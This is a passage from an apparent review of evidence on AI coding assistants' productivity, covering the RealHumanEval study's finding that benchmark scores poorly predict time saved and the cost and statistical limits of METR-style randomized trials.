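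The firms did not adopt AI at random, so the result depends on early and late adopters being on similar paths beforehand. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on factors that have little to do with growth, such as legal and security approval. That is plausible but hard to prove. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from another analytics company, Faros AI, in which review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than individual output. This fits the same account, but the figures don't isolate the effect of AI.

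### RealHumanEval: benchmark scores and people's times

None of these studies tests whether a model with a higher benchmark score saves people more time, but an earlier experiment did. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 people, four fifths of them students, solve short programming problems on a website for 35 minutes. Some had no AI, and the rest had either code completions or a chat window, powered by models of different strengths. As in an editor, the models saw the problem description only if the participant typed it in.

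Better models did reduce the time people took. People without AI averaged 400 seconds per problem. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less and those with CodeLlama-34b took 64 less, while those with the weaker CodeLlama-7b took 10 more. Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and no model significantly raised the number of problems people solved.

The time saved was not proportional to benchmark scores. In the chat version, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with an interval from 11% slower to 25% faster. Mozannar and colleagues later added GPT-4o without random assignment, and it brought no significant further improvement.

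One reason may be that the benchmark tests the wrong kind of problem. AI cut the time people took to reshape data by 26% and to edit existing code by 17%, but they took 11% longer with it on algorithm problems, which came from HumanEval itself. These differences are only suggestive, because each group was small.

What people seemed to like was a poor guide to what helped them:

| Model | Change in time per problem | Completions accepted | Helpfulness rating, out of 10 |
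|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b saved participants about as much time as GPT-3.5, but they accepted a third as many of its completions and rated it the least helpful. They complained that its completions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat answers were slow. How often accepted code remained up to a minute later matched the time savings better than acceptance rate did, since code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b. This somewhat supports using measures like Microsoft's ARC over plain acceptance rate, though the evidence comes from three models from 2024 or earlier.

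### What a trial can settle

A trial like METR's can establish an average effect for particular people using particular tools on particular tasks. It needs no reference edit or simulated user, and it counts the time developers spend reading bad suggestions and repairing bad code, which most benchmarks leave out.

A trial like METR's is too slow and imprecise for choosing between two similar models. The first trial took about 490 hours of developers' time, or $74,000 at METR's rate, and its confidence interval was still 37 points wide. That is a standard error of about 0.079 on the log scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference between two assistants, a trial would need a standard error of about 0.017. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, that would take about 20 times as many tasks, or around 5,000 tasks and 10,000 hours, if the tasks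 varied as much as METR's did. A company that has to pick a model next week can run an A/B experiment on suggestions, but not a trial of this size.

A difference in total time also does not show which suggestion went wrong, or why. To look for causes, METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds and interviewed the developers. The effects of ten of the 21 possible causes still remained unclear.
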